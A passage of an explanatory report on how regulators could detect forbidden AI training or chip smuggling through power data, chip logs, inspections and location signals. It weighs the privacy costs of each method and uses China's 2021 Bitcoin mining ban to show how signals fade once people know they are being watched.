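The middle row allows for the electricity that idle chips use. In Li's model, about 41% of the power that GPUs drew for low-priority jobs was idle power, which they would have drawn even without the jobs.

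The case in the top row is the most realistic, because companies rarely leave thousands of expensive chips unused. If the forbidden job replaces permitted work of similar intensity, even a perfect meter on the building would show almost no change.

Li calculated the power from records of how busy the chips were because Alibaba's data includes no meter readings. The figure also covers a whole fleet, and combining clusters smooths out some variation. A single site's power may therefore swing more, and a small cluster's certainly can. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a 448-GPU cluster whose chips drew 31.2 kW on average in 2021 but 66.1 kW in their busiest minute.

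Averaging over several weeks would remove the daily swing and might reveal a lasting 5 MW increase, but legitimate growth could hide it. Demand from Alibaba's fleet grew by 39% between the first and last weeks of Li's data, so a 5% increase would equal about four weeks' growth.

A faster meter would pick up other fluctuations. Ordinary AI training can make a site's demand rise and fall by tens of megawatts in cycles of one to 20 seconds, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026). A regulator could look for that rhythm, but finding it wouldn't indicate a violation at a site permitted to train some models.

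Outsiders may not know what is normal for a particular site. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that large cloud companies rarely disclose their power loads, which they consider commercially sensitive. Operators typically don't warn grid managers of sudden changes either, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*.

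### What a device report or an inspection would add

If each chip kept a trustworthy record of what it had run, inspectors would need to check very few of them. If 5% of the chips had run the forbidden job, a random sample of 60 would include at least one about 95% of the time. If only 500 chips had run it, inspectors would need a sample of about 600 for the same chance of finding one.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that when a treaty violation requires little computing power, searches for hidden data centers become hopeless, but monitoring every chip individually can still work.

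A visit without such records would add much less, because inspectors would count the same 100,000 chips the company had declared. Wasil and colleagues think data-center inspections would probably need chip activity logs to detect unauthorized training.

Inspectors could also question employees. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a violation on that scale would be hard to hide from all the employees involved. A 5,000-chip job might need far fewer people, and Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number further.

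Another check would compare the chip-hours a site used with the number its declared work should have taken. In the example, declared work would explain only 95% of the chip-hours used. To detect the gap, inspectors would have to predict the declared work's needs to within 5%, but efficiency varies greatly with the type of work, the hardware and the software. Baker and colleagues expect that significant errors could remain.

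The chips' own records are hard to make trustworthy. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips would withstand a determined government. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in such features from Intel and AMD. Harack and colleagues conclude that countries couldn't yet verify an agreement regulating data-center computations, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

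Even a perfect record of use might not identify the customer, so inspectors would also need contracts and payment records for a case under the November rule on rentals.

### The cost in privacy and secrecy

A record detailed enough to expose the forbidden job could also expose the work on the other 95,000 chips. That might include a developer's unreleased model, its training methods and its users' conversations. Baker and colleagues consider reports about which chips a company owns much less sensitive than reports about how it uses them. A location report would therefore reveal few of the company's secrets, but it wouldn't help detect the forbidden job, since none of the chips has moved.

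Harack and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between transparency and security, because the openness that proves a country's compliance may also make the country less secure. One response, suggested by Wasil and colleagues, is to give inspectors enough access to confirm that no unauthorized training is taking place, but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing.

A computer that both sides had examined could enforce such a limit by taking in the records and releasing only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tested confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, in a pilot project with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The partners in that project were willing, but a regulator checking a suspected evader would also have to worry that the operator had tampered with the hardware.

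Evidence gathered from outside raises privacy questions too. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) recounts that in 1991 a federal agent began to suspect Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in his home in Florence, Oregon. Strong grow lights give off heat, so agents pointed a thermal imager at the house from across the street and found parts of it unusually warm. They used the scan, informants' tips and information about Kyllo's utility use to get a search warrant, according to PastPaperHero's *Kyllo v. United States, 533 U.S. 27 (2001)*, a summary for law students.

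The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the scan itself was an illegal search because the agents had no warrant. The civics website Annenberg Classroom explains that police need a warrant to use a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that they could previously have discovered only by going inside.

The decision concerned a home, so it doesn't settle whether US authorities would need a warrant to scan a data center, and it doesn't restrict US satellites over China. But a thermal survey of an American city would record houses as well as businesses, so the same objection could arise.

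The Court was asked about the imager, not the utility records, which can also reveal private information, such as when a factory cuts a shift or a shop is losing business. A regulator looking for small hidden clusters might have to search the records of hundreds of thousands of businesses, nearly all of them innocent. At the declared site in the example, electricity records would reveal much less about the company than a device report would, but also almost nothing about the forbidden job.

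### When people know that someone is watching

A signal usually weakens once the people who produce it learn that regulators are using it. DeepSeek named the chips that trained V3 but not those that trained V4. Dealers who once advertised openly can sell to known customers in private chats. Neither change proves evasion, and a company's silence about its chips becomes less suspicious as more law-abiding companies stop naming theirs.

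When evaders hide a signal, its absence also becomes weaker evidence of compliance. In the earlier example of 1,000 data centers, 20 of the 740 sites without the signal held forbidden chips, or 2.7%. If half of the evaders who would have shown the signal learn to suppress it, the group without the signal grows to 780 sites, and 60 of them, or 7.7%, hold forbidden chips.

Bitcoin mining in China shows that a disappearing signal can be misleading. Miners earn Bitcoin by running specialized computers that make enormous numbers of guesses. Most belong to pools, which combine their members' computing power and share the rewards. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research center, estimates each country's share of mining from location data that several pools provide.

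China banned mining in June 2021. CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) gives Cambridge's figures for that summer, which the center's own articles extend in both directions:

| Month | China's reported share of world Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| June 2021 | 34.3% |
| July 2021 | 0% |
| August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

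The zero for China seemed believable at first. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, noted that Bitcoin miners' total computing power had fallen by 38% in June, roughly China's previous share. This suggested that Chinese miners had all shut down at about the same time.

Seven months later, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) offered a different interpretation. Miners could hardly have found or built enough secret sites in one month to supply 22% of the world's mining. More likely, many had kept operating after the ban and hidden their location from the pools, then apparently became less cautious by September.

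The center's figures support this explanation. They imply a world total of about 121 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second in August and 137 in September, an increase of 16. But reported mining in China rose from zero to 30.5, so the reported total for other countries must have fallen by about 14.5. Even if all the growth took place in China, nearly half of the mining that appeared there in September had probably been counted elsewhere in August.

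Some of it may have been counted in Germany and Ireland. They had a combined share of 9.2% in August, though the center knew of little or no mining there. Their share fell to 5.0% in its next update.

The ban did stop a lot of mining for a while. Analysts can estimate total mining worldwide from how quickly miners find valid guesses, so they could estimate the 38% drop without relying on miners to be honest about their locations. AI has no equivalent public total that would fall when a country's accelerators shut down or rise when they secretly start again.

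The center thinks concealed locations usually have only a moderate effect on its data, except after a sudden shock such as a ban. That is when a government most wants to know whether its policy has worked. An official who relied on the summer's location data when Cambridge published it in October 2021 could easily have concluded that the ban had completely succeeded.

Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025), a summary of a Reuters report, and LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* both still say that China's share of world Bitcoin mining fell to zero after the ban, more than three years after Cambridge cast doubt on that figure. According to the Blockhead article, China's share had recovered to 14% by October 2025.

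### When the rule changes

A rule change can also alter what a signal means, even when nobody changes their behavior. Before the US began approving H200 sales to Chinese customers, an H200 in mainland China was strong evidence that somebody had broken a US rule, but now it may be a licensed import.

Suppose there are 20,000 smuggled H200s in China, and licensed buyers then receive 40,000 more. Beijing might later let in the roughly 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November.

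| Situation | Smuggled H200s | Licensed H200s | Chance that a random H200 is smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before licensed imports | 20,000 | 0 | 100% |
| After the first deliveries | 20,000 | 40,000 | 33% |
| After Beijing admits the rest | 20,000 | 640,000 | 3% |

The amount of smuggling is the same in every row, but finding an H200 goes from near-proof of a violation to very weak evidence of one.

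Knowing more about a chip can restore some of the lost evidence. A photograph of an H200 taken in Shanghai in June 2026 would still be suspicious, because China hadn't yet let in any licensed ones. A serial number might be even more useful. Licensed H200s must pass through the United States for testing, so if the laboratories record their serial numbers, an investigator could check whether a particular chip was among them.

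The November rule had the opposite effect, turning legal activity into a possible violation. After the grace period ends, a data center in Malaysia will need a license to keep renting 5,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, even if the building, its power draw and its customer have not changed.

A regulator that counts suspected violations could therefore see a jump when the grace period ends in February 2027, even if no company has changed what it does. To measure changes in company behavior, it would have to count the same activity before and after the grace period ends, such as all large rentals to Chinese customers, whether or not they were legal at the time.
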